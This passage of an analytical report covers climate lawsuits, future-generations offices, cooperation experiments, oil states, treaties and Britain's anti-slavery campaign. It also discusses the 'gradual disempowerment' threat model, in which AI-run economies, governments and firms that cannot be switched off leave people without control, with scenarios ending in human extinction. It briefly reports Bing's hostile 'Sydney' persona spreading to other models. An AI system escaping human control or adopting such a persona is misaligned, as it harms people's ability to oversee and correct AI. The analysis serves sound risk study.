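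In 2020 a federal appeals court dismissed the case by two votes to one. The majority accepted that warming was harming some of the claimants and that federal policy might well have contributed to it. But they held that no court had the power to order the plan the claimants wanted and supervise it for decades, and that the claimants would have to persuade Congress and the voters. The dissenting judge compared the government to one that shuts down the country's defences as an asteroid approaches. The claimants then narrowed their request to a declaration of their rights. The appeals court ordered the case closed in May 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in March 2025, after almost ten years without a trial.

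In October 2025, after *Juliana* had ended, a federal judge in Montana relied on it as precedent to dismiss a suit by 22 young people against President Trump's energy orders.

Sixteen young people made a smaller request in *Held v. Montana*, filed in 2020, and won. Montana's constitution promises a "clean and healthful environment" for present and future generations, while the federal constitution does not mention the environment. The plaintiffs challenged one provision of state law, which barred officials from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects such as coal mines, so the judge only had to strike it down. She did so in August 2023 after a full trial, and the state's supreme court upheld her decision six to one in December 2024.

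The state argued that its emissions were too small to matter and that one state's permits could not change the climate. Its supreme court rejected this, reasoning that the right would mean nothing if every polluter could excuse itself by pointing to the others. A few months later, the World Court used similar reasoning about countries.

The Montana ruling brought limited practical gains. Officials may now count greenhouse gases, but the ruling did not require them to refuse any permit. In 2025 the legislature rewrote the review law, accepting some assessment of emissions but stressing that reviews inform officials and do not give them grounds to reject a project.

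The three cases differ most in what the plaintiffs needed a court to order. The Montana court struck down a provision and the German court told parliament to finish a law, but the American federal courts would have had to oversee an energy policy. The Montana and German cases, which succeeded, also relied on constitutional text about future generations that earlier politicians wrote in 1972 and 1994, respectively. This is some evidence that people can bind their successors, at least if the promise is hard to amend and requires little sacrifice when they make it.

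### Claimants who are already alive

Apart from the future generations Hansen represented, every claimant in these cases was already alive. The German judges said explicitly that the claimants were asserting their own rights, and that people who do not yet exist have no individual rights to assert.

The difference between young plaintiffs and future people hardly matters for the coming decades. Someone who was ten in 2021 will be 89 in 2100, so she has a stake in most of this century's warming, and anything she wins also protects people born in 2060. The difference matters more afterwards, because seas will keep rising for centuries. The two groups' interests can also conflict. A young worker may gain from a cheap measure that delays damage until 2150, and nobody in court would have a reason to object.

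The offices also did not clearly separate unborn people from young people already alive. Shoham defined future generations as the unborn but agreed to speak for living children too, which gave him allies. Rose and Hoffmann note that the Welsh commissioner's reports apply the official definition inconsistently and give a large role to today's young people.

The *non-identity problem*, which Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arises only for the unborn. A large change in energy policy alters where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive children, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. After a century or two, hardly anyone alive would have existed under the other policy. A woman in 2200 who lives on a hotter, poorer planet but still has a life worth living can't complain that our emissions made her worse off, because without them she would not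 have been born. The usual reply is that an act can be wrong without making any particular person worse off. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. Most philosophers accept some version of this, though they disagree about cases in which the number of people changes. Smith observes that the problem has little influence on practical politics, where people argue about what future generations need and seldom about whether they can have interests at all.

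### Two laboratory experiments

There are too few offices and lawsuits for future people to show which features of a procedure help them, but experiments can vary one feature at a time.

In *Cooperating with the future* (*Nature*, 2014), Oliver Hauser, David Rand and colleagues recruited people online and put them in groups of five, each representing one generation. Each group received a pool of 100 units, worth real money, and each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled and another group could play. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each generation, there was a 70% chance that the game would continue. A sustainable share was 10 units per player, but a player earned the most by taking 20.

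When players chose individually, they almost always destroyed the pool, even though roughly two-thirds of them took no more than 10. One player who takes 20 is enough to destroy it, because the total reaches 60 if the other four take 10 each.

The researchers then let the group vote. Each player proposed an amount, and everyone received the median, the third-highest of the five proposals. Groups now consistently preserved the pool, partly because a median vote needs only three restrained players. If two-thirds of players are restrained and groups form at random, 79% of groups contain at least three restrained players, but only about 13% contain five. Voting also reassured players who were willing to hold back only if others did.

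In another version, the vote bound only three of the five players while the other two could take what they liked, and the pool collapsed again. The Paris Agreement lets countries choose their own targets, so it is closer to this version than to the successful one.

Yoshio Kamijo, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues tested a proxy for future generations in *Negotiating with the future* (2017). Japanese students in groups of three, each group again representing a generation, discussed and chose between two ways of earning money. The first paid the group 3,600 yen but reduced both options for the next group by 900 yen. The second paid 2,700 yen and left the next group's options unchanged. Groups chose the second, sustainable option 28% of the time when no member was asked to speak for future generations, and 60% of the time when one was. That member could take part in the discussion but had no veto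 and no extra money to offer.

That is a large effect, and it gives some hope for proxies without power. But the sample was small, and a student asked to represent the future can guess what result the researchers hope for, as can the other two members of the group. That student also made up a third of the group, whereas no commissioner has had a third of the votes in a cabinet.

National policy differs from both experiments in less obvious ways. The players gave up a few dollars or some hundreds of yen, and nobody's job was at stake. They knew exactly where the threshold was and what would happen if they crossed it, so a lobbyist could not have cast doubt on it. The next generation consisted of people like themselves who would play soon, and it is easier to sympathize with them than with strangers in 2150. The experiments also could not have predicted how the Israeli and Hungarian offices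 failed, because nobody could abolish the rules halfway through a game.

Experiments such as Hauser's can rule out some explanations. If most players had not cared about those who came later, voting would not have saved the pool, because the median player would have voted to empty it. The results suggest that a rule that binds everyone can matter more than changing anyone's values, at least when restraint requires little sacrifice. Only real decisions can show how far this holds when the sacrifice is large. The Japanese town of Yahaba began testing this in 2015, when it asked some residents to plan as though they were living in 2060. They favoured more ambitious long-term projects than neighbours who planned as themselves. The town would have to pay for these projects from its real budget.

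## How people could lose influence in an economy run by AI

Future people need commissioners and lawyers to speak for them because they can't withhold anything from people alive today. Most living adults have more leverage because employers need their work, governments need their taxes, and generals need them to follow orders. In an AI-run economy, most people could lose much of this leverage without anyone defeating them in a war or an election.

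Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a detailed version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and they also presented it in a position paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They offer reasoning and historical examples but no new data, so the strength of the argument depends on its premises.

### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. Governments, markets and cultures mostly give people what they want, though imperfectly and not automatically.
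2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't work without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose some of both kinds of control.
4. Where institutions already reward behaviour that harms people, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did.
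5. Whoever gains influence in one area can use it in the others, so the problems spread.
6. If the economy, culture and state all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

The most important claim is that people are protected when their rulers depend on their work. Even a king who cared nothing for his subjects had to keep enough of them fed and willing to work. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this protection because nobody has seen a society without it.

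You can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and you can pay for it because someone wants your work. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output and that about 60% of output has gone to labour for over a century. Some other measures show labour's share falling since about 2000, but most people still get most of their income from work. If AI does the work, that income goes elsewhere by default, and strikes and boycotts lose their force.

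On this account, states built schools and extended the vote partly because they needed taxpayers, skilled workers and conscripts. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies' profits and relied on automated surveillance and weapons would need its citizens much less. AI systems might also write and interpret laws too complicated for citizens to follow.

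Culture is harder to assess. Ideas used to need people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now spread ideas too. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations online, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and the example doesn't establish that a dangerous ideology could survive in the same way, but it does show that a pattern of behaviour can pass between AI systems through public text.

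Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would only move the problem from the economy to the state. People would then depend on the government for their living when it no longer needed them, while the companies would have the money to lobby it.

People could lose influence even if no AI system seeks power. A company that insists on human approval for each decision will lose business to a faster rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how firms could replace their managers with AI without anyone intending to give up authority. It suggests that firms might eventually be no more able to switch off these systems than we are to switch off the power grid. Workers and employers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would make the replacement more likely.

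By late 2026 this process had barely begun. AI systems were writing much of the code at some of the companies that build them, but people still held most jobs, paid most taxes and staffed every army. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people could move to others. The argument holds only if AI can do nearly all of those other tasks as well, and more cheaply.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

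One of the two outcomes Kulveit and colleagues describe is *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay prosperous, or become more so, while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. People might live on dividends or a basic income while AI systems direct most investment towards goals that have little to do with what people want. Elections might continue, with politicians relying on AI for advice about what to propose and even about what the law is. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more art than before and share it more widely, but have little influence over the states around them.

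In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is rich. If a family's income doubles but bidding by AI companies triples the price of land and energy, the family can afford only two-thirds as much of both. It might still have excellent free entertainment, because computing would be cheap even while farmland was expensive.

Neither outcome has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale of human agency from 0 to 1 and counts a low score as a permanent loss only if people have no realistic way to recover their influence. It adds that depending on AI need not lead to disempowerment. For example, we depend on the people who run the water supply, but we are not in their power because we can replace them. An argument that disempowerment would be permanent therefore has to show that people could not later take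 back the control they handed over. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect this, such as lost skills and automated policing, but these are the most speculative parts of their case.

### Harm that no company intends

Researchers have also written about how losing influence could lead to physical harm. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no person or AI system sets out to kill anyone. "Multipolar" means having many powerful actors instead of one.

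In the main story, competing firms sell software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that it replaces most managers, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and energy start to trade mainly with one another, until together they can operate without human input. Critch calls this a *production web*. The replaced workers get generous retirement packages, and consumers get plenty of cheap goods. Regulators can't follow the transactions, and courts see no injury because prices are low. By the time people realise that the companies are working towards something harmful, society depends on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

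Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of falling behind. In the bank version, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't matter who is in front. So making one company's AI safer would not be enough, because another company would take its place.

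A hypothetical example illustrates the underlying problem. Suppose everyone in a region belongs to one of 100 equal groups, and each group owns one company run by an AI manager. All the companies can pump water from the same aquifer. Pumping earns a company $10 million a year and does $50 million of damage, spread evenly over everyone. Each group bears only $500,000 of the damage from its own company, so it gains if its company pumps. But when all 100 companies pump, each group gains $10 million and loses $50 million, which leaves it $40 million worse off even though its AI manager served it faithfully.

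The owners could avoid this by agreeing to a limit, and faithful AI managers might be good at negotiating one. This is the main reason to doubt Critch's ending, which requires people to repeatedly fail to agree, even when their own lives are at stake. They might fail partly because stopping to consult slows a company down. Each board may tell its system to act faster and ask less often, while wishing that all the other boards would do the opposite. But governments have banned leaded petrol and the gases that damaged the ozone layer without waiting for companies to agree. Critch's ending is plausible only if governments first become weak, captured or dependent, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

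Running out of oxygen is a remote worry, since burning all known fossil fuel reserves would use up well under 1% of the oxygen in the air. Water and farmland are scarcer, and people could lose access to them just by being outbid.

Critch is much more confident. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of a further 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. This is one researcher's judgement, and few of the steps behind it can be tested yet.

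### Owning the machines

A common objection is that people would still own the companies. Wages might vanish, but dividends would replace them, and the owners could tell the AI systems what to do.

Kulveit and colleagues reply with an example from Beren Millidge. The English landed aristocracy owned most of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began, but still lost power to entrepreneurs because the new industries grew so much faster than income from land. Modern investors could avoid that particular mistake by buying shares in everything. They would still have to live on part of the returns, while an AI-run company could reinvest all of its profits. If everyone earns the same return, and a family spends a fraction $c$ of its wealth each year while the rest of the economy spends nothing, the family's share of total wealth after $t$ years is

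$$s_t = s_0\,(1-c)^t.$$

If returns are 20% a year and a family spends 5% of its wealth each year, after thirty years it will be 51 times richer, but its share of the economy will have fallen to 21% of what it was. Most families would gladly accept this relative disempowerment. A family that spent only 0.1% a year would keep 97% of its share. Diluted ownership is therefore a weak reason to expect disaster for people who start with a lot of capital.

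Owners have more reason to worry about control. Courts and police have to enforce their claims to shares, so they would depend on the state as much as anyone. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes placing AI agents inside corporations with human owners, and considers the objection that such companies would speed up disempowerment. It answers that the profits from automation have to go somewhere, and that it isn't clear these corporations would be worse for people than AI systems without such corporations. It leaves other kinds of disempowerment to politics. This is a reasonable defence of the proposal, but it assumes that people will still be able to address those problems through politics.

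Most people also have very little capital. The poorer half of the world's adults own about 2% of its wealth, according to the World Inequality Lab, a research centre in Paris. The objection holds for them only if someone gives them shares or a basic income.

### Votes, and governments that live on oil

People without capital might vote for that income. Some governments already get their money from oil instead of taxes, so there is some evidence on whether a government would keep listening to voters it did not need. Political scientists call these governments *rentier states*, after the rent, or unearned income, that they collect.

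In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Ross tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's political system from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and estimated

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Regime}_{i,t} = {} & a + b_1\text{Oil}_{i,t-5} + b_2\text{Minerals}_{i,t-5} + b_3\log\text{Income}_{i,t-5} \\ & + b_4\text{Islam}_i + b_5\text{OECD}_i + b_6\text{Regime}_{i,t-5} + \text{year effects.}\end{aligned}$$

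Here $i$ is the country, $t$ is the year, and the oil and minerals variables measure exports of each as a share of the economy five years earlier. If $b_1$ is negative, countries with more oil end up less democratic than otherwise similar countries that started from the same score. Ross found a strong negative effect, and not only in the Middle East. Other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not.

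He then looked for the cause and found at least limited support for three explanations. Oil governments can keep taxes low and buy loyalty. They can also pay for more police and soldiers. Finally, their economies can grow without the education and specialised work that usually help people to organise. The first two closely match the fears about AI. The third applies less well to rich countries, whose people are already educated and organised, unless schooling declines because nobody expects to need it.

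Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and a statistical model can't control for all of them. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore tested whether oil blocks democracy by comparing each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. They found no tendency for countries to become less democratic, or to democratise more slowly, as their oil income rose. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they classed 45 as helped or unaffected and eight as possibly harmed.

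Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the long record is little help in judging oil's effect. Until the 1970s foreign companies also took most of the profits. Governments began to collect the money themselves when they nationalised the industry, a process that peaked in 1973–1976. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those that produced at least $100 per person, and at five times the rate of those that produced at least $500. The result held when Andersen and Ross compared each country with its own past, as Haber and Menaldo had done. They also objected to judging oil's effect from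 resource-rich countries alone, because most of these did become more democratic, but more slowly than other countries.

Ross was defending his own earlier work, but he used his critics' data, and the timing fits the theory well. If some general feature of oil-rich regions were the cause, one would not expect the gap to open just after governments took over the revenue. The question is not settled. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent used several measures of democracy in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* and found no robust long-run effect of oil income. Smith and Waldner stress in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021) that results vary by region and that substantial evidence points against a political curse.

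The studies give moderate support to the premise that governments concede less to people whose taxes they don't need. But they mostly concern dictatorships that stayed dictatorships, whereas the AI argument is also about democracies that decay. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Botswana has relied largely on diamonds since the 1970s, and its voters removed the ruling party in 2024 after 58 years. Venezuela was also a democracy with oil, but its democracy did not last. Three countries are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that existing institutions can survive resource revenue, though not reliably.

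Rentier states also show that people can have little political influence without being poor. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries with extensive public services. Their citizens have little say over the government but are mostly well provided for, which is closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares states that would tax AI instead of workers to oil states, and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman.

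AI might make rulers even less dependent on their citizens than oil has. An oil-rich ruler still needs loyal human officers and usually spends a lot to keep them content, but a ruler with automated security forces might not have to.

### Pensioners

Pensioners are probably the best counterexample to the claim that people must be productive to have influence. Most do no paid work, they can't strike, and few would be recruited by an army. Yet in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the average income of people over 65 is almost nine-tenths of the average for the whole population, and governments that try to cut pensions often face a political backlash.

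Votes seem to explain much of this. Children produce as little as pensioners but can't vote. In Britain, 31% of children lived in relative poverty after housing costs in 2023–24, compared with 16% of pensioners. The comparison is imperfect, because children share the income of parents who may be out of work, while many pensioners own their homes. But it suggests that a group with votes can do well even if it has no labour to withhold.

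Defenders of the disempowerment argument can answer that pensioners are a minority whom workers support. Workers agree to this partly because they have a stake of their own in pensions, since they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. They also pay the taxes, so a government that pays pensions still depends on the human economy. If AI did all the work, there would be no human workers to provide this support or pay these taxes.

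This answer has less force than it seems to, because almost all voters would then want a generous income from the state, and nobody would have to persuade a working majority to pay for it. The important question is whether elections would still decide what the government does. Pensioners have only ever voted in states that needed other people's labour, so their record can't settle this. The oil states come closer to a test, but most had no competitive elections to begin with. The pensioner case therefore refutes the simple claim that unproductive people always lose out, but leaves open the stronger claim that votes lose their value once a government needs no people at all.

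### AI systems that act for people

If AI lets companies and governments outmanoeuvre ordinary people, people could use their own AI systems to read contracts, follow legislation and negotiate for them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest such delegates, among other measures. The delegates could help most with complexity, by explaining laws that citizens would never have time to read.

Delegates are useful only if they represent people accurately. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. These teams might outperform unaided people while producing work that drifts from their human members' values. The economy's work would then reflect human values less, even though each person had chosen to use an assistant.

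Even a perfect AI delegate mainly helps a person argue their case, because it can offer or withhold only what that person has. A jobless person's AI, bargaining with a company that needs neither their work nor their spending, is in much the same position as a commissioner for future generations. In the aquifer example, everyone lost even though all the AI managers were faithful. Delegates could give people more leverage by helping them combine what they have. A million customers who each spend a little can hurt a company if their AI systems organise a boycott, and voters who don't know one another can gain influence in the same way. This works only while people still have money to spend and votes that count.

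### Resistance

People may also resist losing influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for neglecting this. In Jedlička's reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers, giving little attention to strikes, political parties and revolts. He says they also assume that automated security forces would put down any rebellion, and that they picture much the same process everywhere, although the EU's labour protections and China's party control would probably lead to very different results. Fear of disempowerment could itself cause a political rupture long before AI could disempower people.

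Jedlička cites some recent evidence of resistance to AI. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on its use. Others have gone on hunger strike against AI companies or tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. He also points out that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled, so they may organise better than the weavers whom machines replaced two centuries ago.

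History is less encouraging than he suggests. The Luddites broke machines in 1811–1812 and farm workers did the same in the 1830s, but he concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. British workers gained much more through unions and the vote in the following century, when factories needed more and more of them. Resistance to AI would have to succeed while employers needed people less and less. Timing matters because a strike still costs an employer money in 2026 but would not after full automation.

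Jedlička's point about differences between countries has a similar weakness. Kulveit and colleagues expect some governments to hold back, and they fear that the countries that don't will become the most powerful. Whether they do depends on how large an advantage they gain. If keeping people in some control cost 1% of output, a country could probably afford it for a long time, but at 50% it would struggle to defend itself. Nobody knows which figure is closer. Jedlička's criticism gives us reason to think a smooth, worldwide slide into powerlessness is less likely, but not to predict which side would win the conflicts he expects.

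### Who would lose leverage first

The people who lose their jobs first may not be the first to lose influence. A programmer in California who loses a job to AI next year may own a house and some shares, and can vote for the government that taxes the AI companies. A garment worker in Bangladesh might keep her job longer, because cheap and dexterous robots are harder to build than software, but she has less to fall back on if she loses it.

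The table compares what different people could still use if nobody needed their work. The entries are rough judgements about typical cases.

| | Leverage through work today | Substantial capital | Vote in a country that is home to large AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| American shareholder | Some | Yes | Yes |
| American worker without savings | Yes | No | Yes |
| American pensioner | No | Often | Yes |
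| Chinese factory worker | Yes | Seldom | No competitive elections |
| Bangladeshi garment worker | Yes | No | No |
| Kenyan office worker | Yes | Seldom | No |

Full automation would take away everyone's leverage in the first column. The shareholder, the American worker and the pensioner would all still have some other leverage. The Bangladeshi and Kenyan workers could still vote in their own countries, but their governments would have no large AI companies to tax. Their main way to earn money from richer countries is often work that foreigners pay for, such as sewing clothes or answering customers' calls.

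The Gulf states show how a government can divide income that few people had to work for. About nine-tenths of the residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners. Citizens receive generous benefits from the oil and gas revenue, and foreign workers receive wages for as long as someone employs them. A country that grew rich from AI might well be generous to its own citizens and give nothing to anyone else, since only its citizens could vote on it.

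### Countries without AI companies

Few countries play much part in producing advanced AI. In 2025, researchers at Oxford counted 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI. Stanford's AI Index credited American institutions with 40 notable models in 2024, Chinese ones with 15 and European ones with three. These numbers will have changed, but the poorest countries do not appear to have caught up.

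Poor countries have little say in the rules for AI. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance, while seven rich countries belonged to all of them. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a regular dialogue on AI, open to every member. Small and poor states can speak there, but the dialogue can't tax or regulate companies.

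Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, looked at what African governments want from AI. They read 35 speeches and statements from 2023–2026, along with the AI strategies of thirteen governments and the African Union, and rated each by hand. All fourteen strategies heavily emphasised economic development. Six, including those of Egypt and Senegal, paid little attention to safety. When governments discussed risks, they mostly named disinformation, privacy and lost jobs, and seldom mentioned the concentration of power or dependence on foreign technology. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and an official strategy may differ a lot from what a government does.

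A government with too few doctors and unreliable electricity has good reason to concentrate on what AI could do for it. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". Refusing to use AI would leave his country poorer and give it no more control over the companies that make AI. But Iluobe and Selvan are right that dependence builds up early, since a ministry that runs on a foreign AI system will struggle to change supplier later. They also cite evidence that large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as urgent.

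Poor countries could try to tax AI services that people use on their territory, even if the company is abroad. Canada tried something similar with a 3% tax on large technology companies' digital revenue. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and Canada dropped it within days, just before the first payments were due. Malawi would have much less to bargain with than Canada, which is a member of the G7 and one of America's largest trading partners.

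Data centres and robots require copper, cobalt and other metals, so poor countries that mine them, such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zambia, might gain leverage in an AI-run economy. But that leverage would belong mainly to whoever controls the mines. If machines did the digging, the Congolese government could collect the revenue without needing Congolese miners, much as oil states do now.

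## What the climate cases show about people without power, and where the comparison fails

If AI took over most work and most people lost their leverage, they would be in a position like that of climate victims since the first UN talks. The table lists what those victims and others acting for them asked for and what they had obtained by November 2026.

| Case | What people sought | What they obtained | Time | Can anyone enforce it? |
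|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C limit | A limit well below 1.5°C | A promise of "pursuing efforts" towards 1.5°C | 6 years (2009–2015) | No, governments set their own targets |
| Compensation for rising seas | A pool with compulsory contributions | A fund with voluntary contributions and no payments yet | 32 years (1991–2023) | No |
| World Court opinion | A statement of what states owe one another | A unanimous statement, including a duty to prevent harm | 2 years from the UN's request | Only in a court with authority over the state |
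| *Lliuya v. RWE* | About €17,000 for flood protection | Acceptance that a large emitter can be liable | 10 years (2015–2025) | No, he lost |
| Torres Strait Islanders | Orders to protect their islands | Findings of fact in their favour | 5 years so far | No, they lost and have appealed |
| American social cost of carbon | Official decisions that count damage abroad | $190 a ton in 2023, then no official value | 15 years (2010–2025) | No, a president withdrew it |
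| Offices in Israel and Hungary | A proxy with power to delay or suspend decisions | Both offices, for a few years | 2001–2006 and 2008–2011 | No, parliaments removed the powers |
| *Urgenda* (Netherlands) | A 25% cut in emissions by 2020 | The cut | 6 years (2013–2019) | Yes |
| *Neubauer* (Germany) | A stronger climate law | Higher targets and an earlier date for neutrality | About a year | Yes, though parliament loosened the law in 2024 |
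| *Held v. Montana* | An end to a ban on considering greenhouse gases | The end of the ban | 4 years (2020–2024) | Yes, but officials may still grant permits |
| *Juliana* (United States) | A national plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions | Nothing | 10 years (2015–2025) | – |

Recognition has come more easily than money in these cases. Vanuatu, Lliuya and the Torres Strait Islanders all got judges to accept part of their arguments, but none of them has received compensation. Recognition was easier mainly in that it required less of the other side. It was not always quick, and governments took 24 years to give loss and damage its own article in a treaty. Recognition also tends to come before money, so recent claims often have only the first. But the demand for compensation is now 35 years old, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

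Emission cuts fit the pattern less well. Dutch and German claimants won stricter climate policies, and the Germans did so faster than the islands won a phrase in the Paris Agreement. Both groups lived in the countries whose emissions they wanted to reduce, and their governments obey their courts. The Bangladeshi and Nepali claimants in the German case won nothing in the same ruling. Belonging to the society that makes the decision seems to matter more than whether people ask for words or action.

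Words can also be hard to get, as Vanuatu found at COP30 and the *Juliana* plaintiffs found when they asked only for a declaration.

This report covers well-known cases, so it leaves out people who never found a lawyer or a delegation to speak for them, which probably makes the record look better than it is.

### The ozone treaty and the Kyoto Protocol

If a state's own stake in a problem matters as much as the climate cases suggest, we should expect powerful states to act readily on a global problem that threatens their own people. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2007) compared two treaties that offer a test of this.

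Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and governments later agreed to stop using them altogether. By the time Sunstein wrote, global emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals had fallen by more than 95%. The United States led the push for the ozone treaty but rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change ten years later, and Sunstein's figures for the United States alone suggest why.

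| Effect on the United States | Montreal (1985 dollars) | Kyoto (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if all parties complied | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Benefit if only the United States complied | $1,373 billion | About zero |
| Cost | $21 billion | $325 billion |

The Environmental Protection Agency projected more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls on ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1987 the Senate voted 80–2 to ask President Reagan for aggressive action to protect the ozone layer. Ten years later it voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that would harm the economy or exempt developing countries.

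The difference in cost doesn't explain this by itself. Americans would still have paid more than they gained if Kyoto had cost them only $21 billion, and they would still have gained about eleven times what they paid if Montreal had cost them $325 billion. On these figures, at least, the result is determined by how much Americans stood to gain.

The Kyoto figures are much less certain. Nordhaus and his colleague Joseph Boyer expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. They estimated that it would cost the United States between $91 billion and $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. A lower discount rate would raise the estimated benefits. Sunstein uses the numbers as evidence of what officials believed at the time and does not claim that they are right.

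Sunstein also concedes a more serious weakness, which is that American interests did not clearly conflict with the world's in either case. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that Kyoto would leave the world as a whole worse off too, by roughly $120–240 billion, so a perfectly altruistic government that believed them might also have refused. He answers that the White House economists who made the case for the ozone treaty counted only American costs and benefits. I find this fairly convincing about motives, but the comparison still lacks a case in which helping the world would clearly have hurt the United States.

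Magraw (2008) objects that climate change comes from a much broader set of activities than ozone loss and requires much deeper changes. He is right, and this is a reason not to attribute all of the difference between the two responses to self-interest. American companies were already developing substitutes for CFCs in the 1980s, but nobody could yet replace coal and oil cheaply.

Poor countries also had leverage in the ozone treaty negotiations. They used few CFCs and had done little to damage the ozone layer, but they could have ruined the agreement by starting to make the chemicals. They got a ten-year delay and a fund that initially provided $400 million. By contrast, a country that turns to the loss and damage fund after a flood has destroyed its bridges has no comparable leverage.

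When people in power have no stake of their own in protecting others, concern for strangers does not seem to replace much of that motive. Sunstein cites a study that inferred from American laws that the country values a foreign life at 1/200 of an American one. As a welfare weight, this would be 0.005, a tenth of the lowest weight in the invented example in the first section.

### Britain and the slave trade

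Powerful states have occasionally spent a lot to help people who could do little for them in return. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, studied Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade from 1807 to 1867, which they consider the most expensive example in modern history.

British ships carried 52% of the Africans transported as slaves between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and freed the slaves in the colonies from 1833. The navy stopped other countries' slave ships, which led to disputes with France and the United States and a short war with Brazil. About 5,000 Britons died, mostly of disease.

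Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years. Patrols, courts and diplomacy account for only 0.05%. Most of the rest was lost business, including the slave trade itself (0.55%) and exports to Britain's declining sugar colonies (0.54%). Consumers also paid more for sugar. The items add up to 1.95%, so the total may correct for overlaps. Even half the estimate would be far above modern development aid without commercial conditions, which averaged 0.23% of rich countries' income in 1975–1996. For today's rich countries, 1.8% of income would be more than a trillion dollars a year, above even the highest estimate of loss and damage in 2030.

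Concern for Africans was only part of the reason for Britain's campaign against slavery. By the mid-18th century, most Britons already thought slavery was wrong but did nothing about it. The campaign's core supporters were Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as one part of a corrupt system run by planters, aristocrats and bishops. They feared that God would punish England if it did not reform. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the Dissenters were willing to bear the cost because they believed they were saving their own country.

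The Dissenters also had leverage. Their three largest churches included only about 3.5% of adults in 1807 and 6% by the mid-1830s, but the main parties were so evenly matched that a small, organised group could decide who governed. Dissenters helped the Whigs win in 1832 and could then insist on emancipation. The government paid £20 million in compensation, all of it to slave owners.

Other writers give more credit to principle. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of parliamentary votes on ending the naval patrols, which found that members supported the patrols mainly for ideological reasons. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, argues that people and nations deliberately ended the trade because they had come to see it as a violation of human rights, and that treaties and courts were essential tools. Gwee and Tan's result is compatible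 with Kaufmann and Pape's account, because a member who voted from religious conviction was also voting on ideology. Kaufmann and Pape mainly disagree with Martinez about whether that conviction concerned humanity or England.

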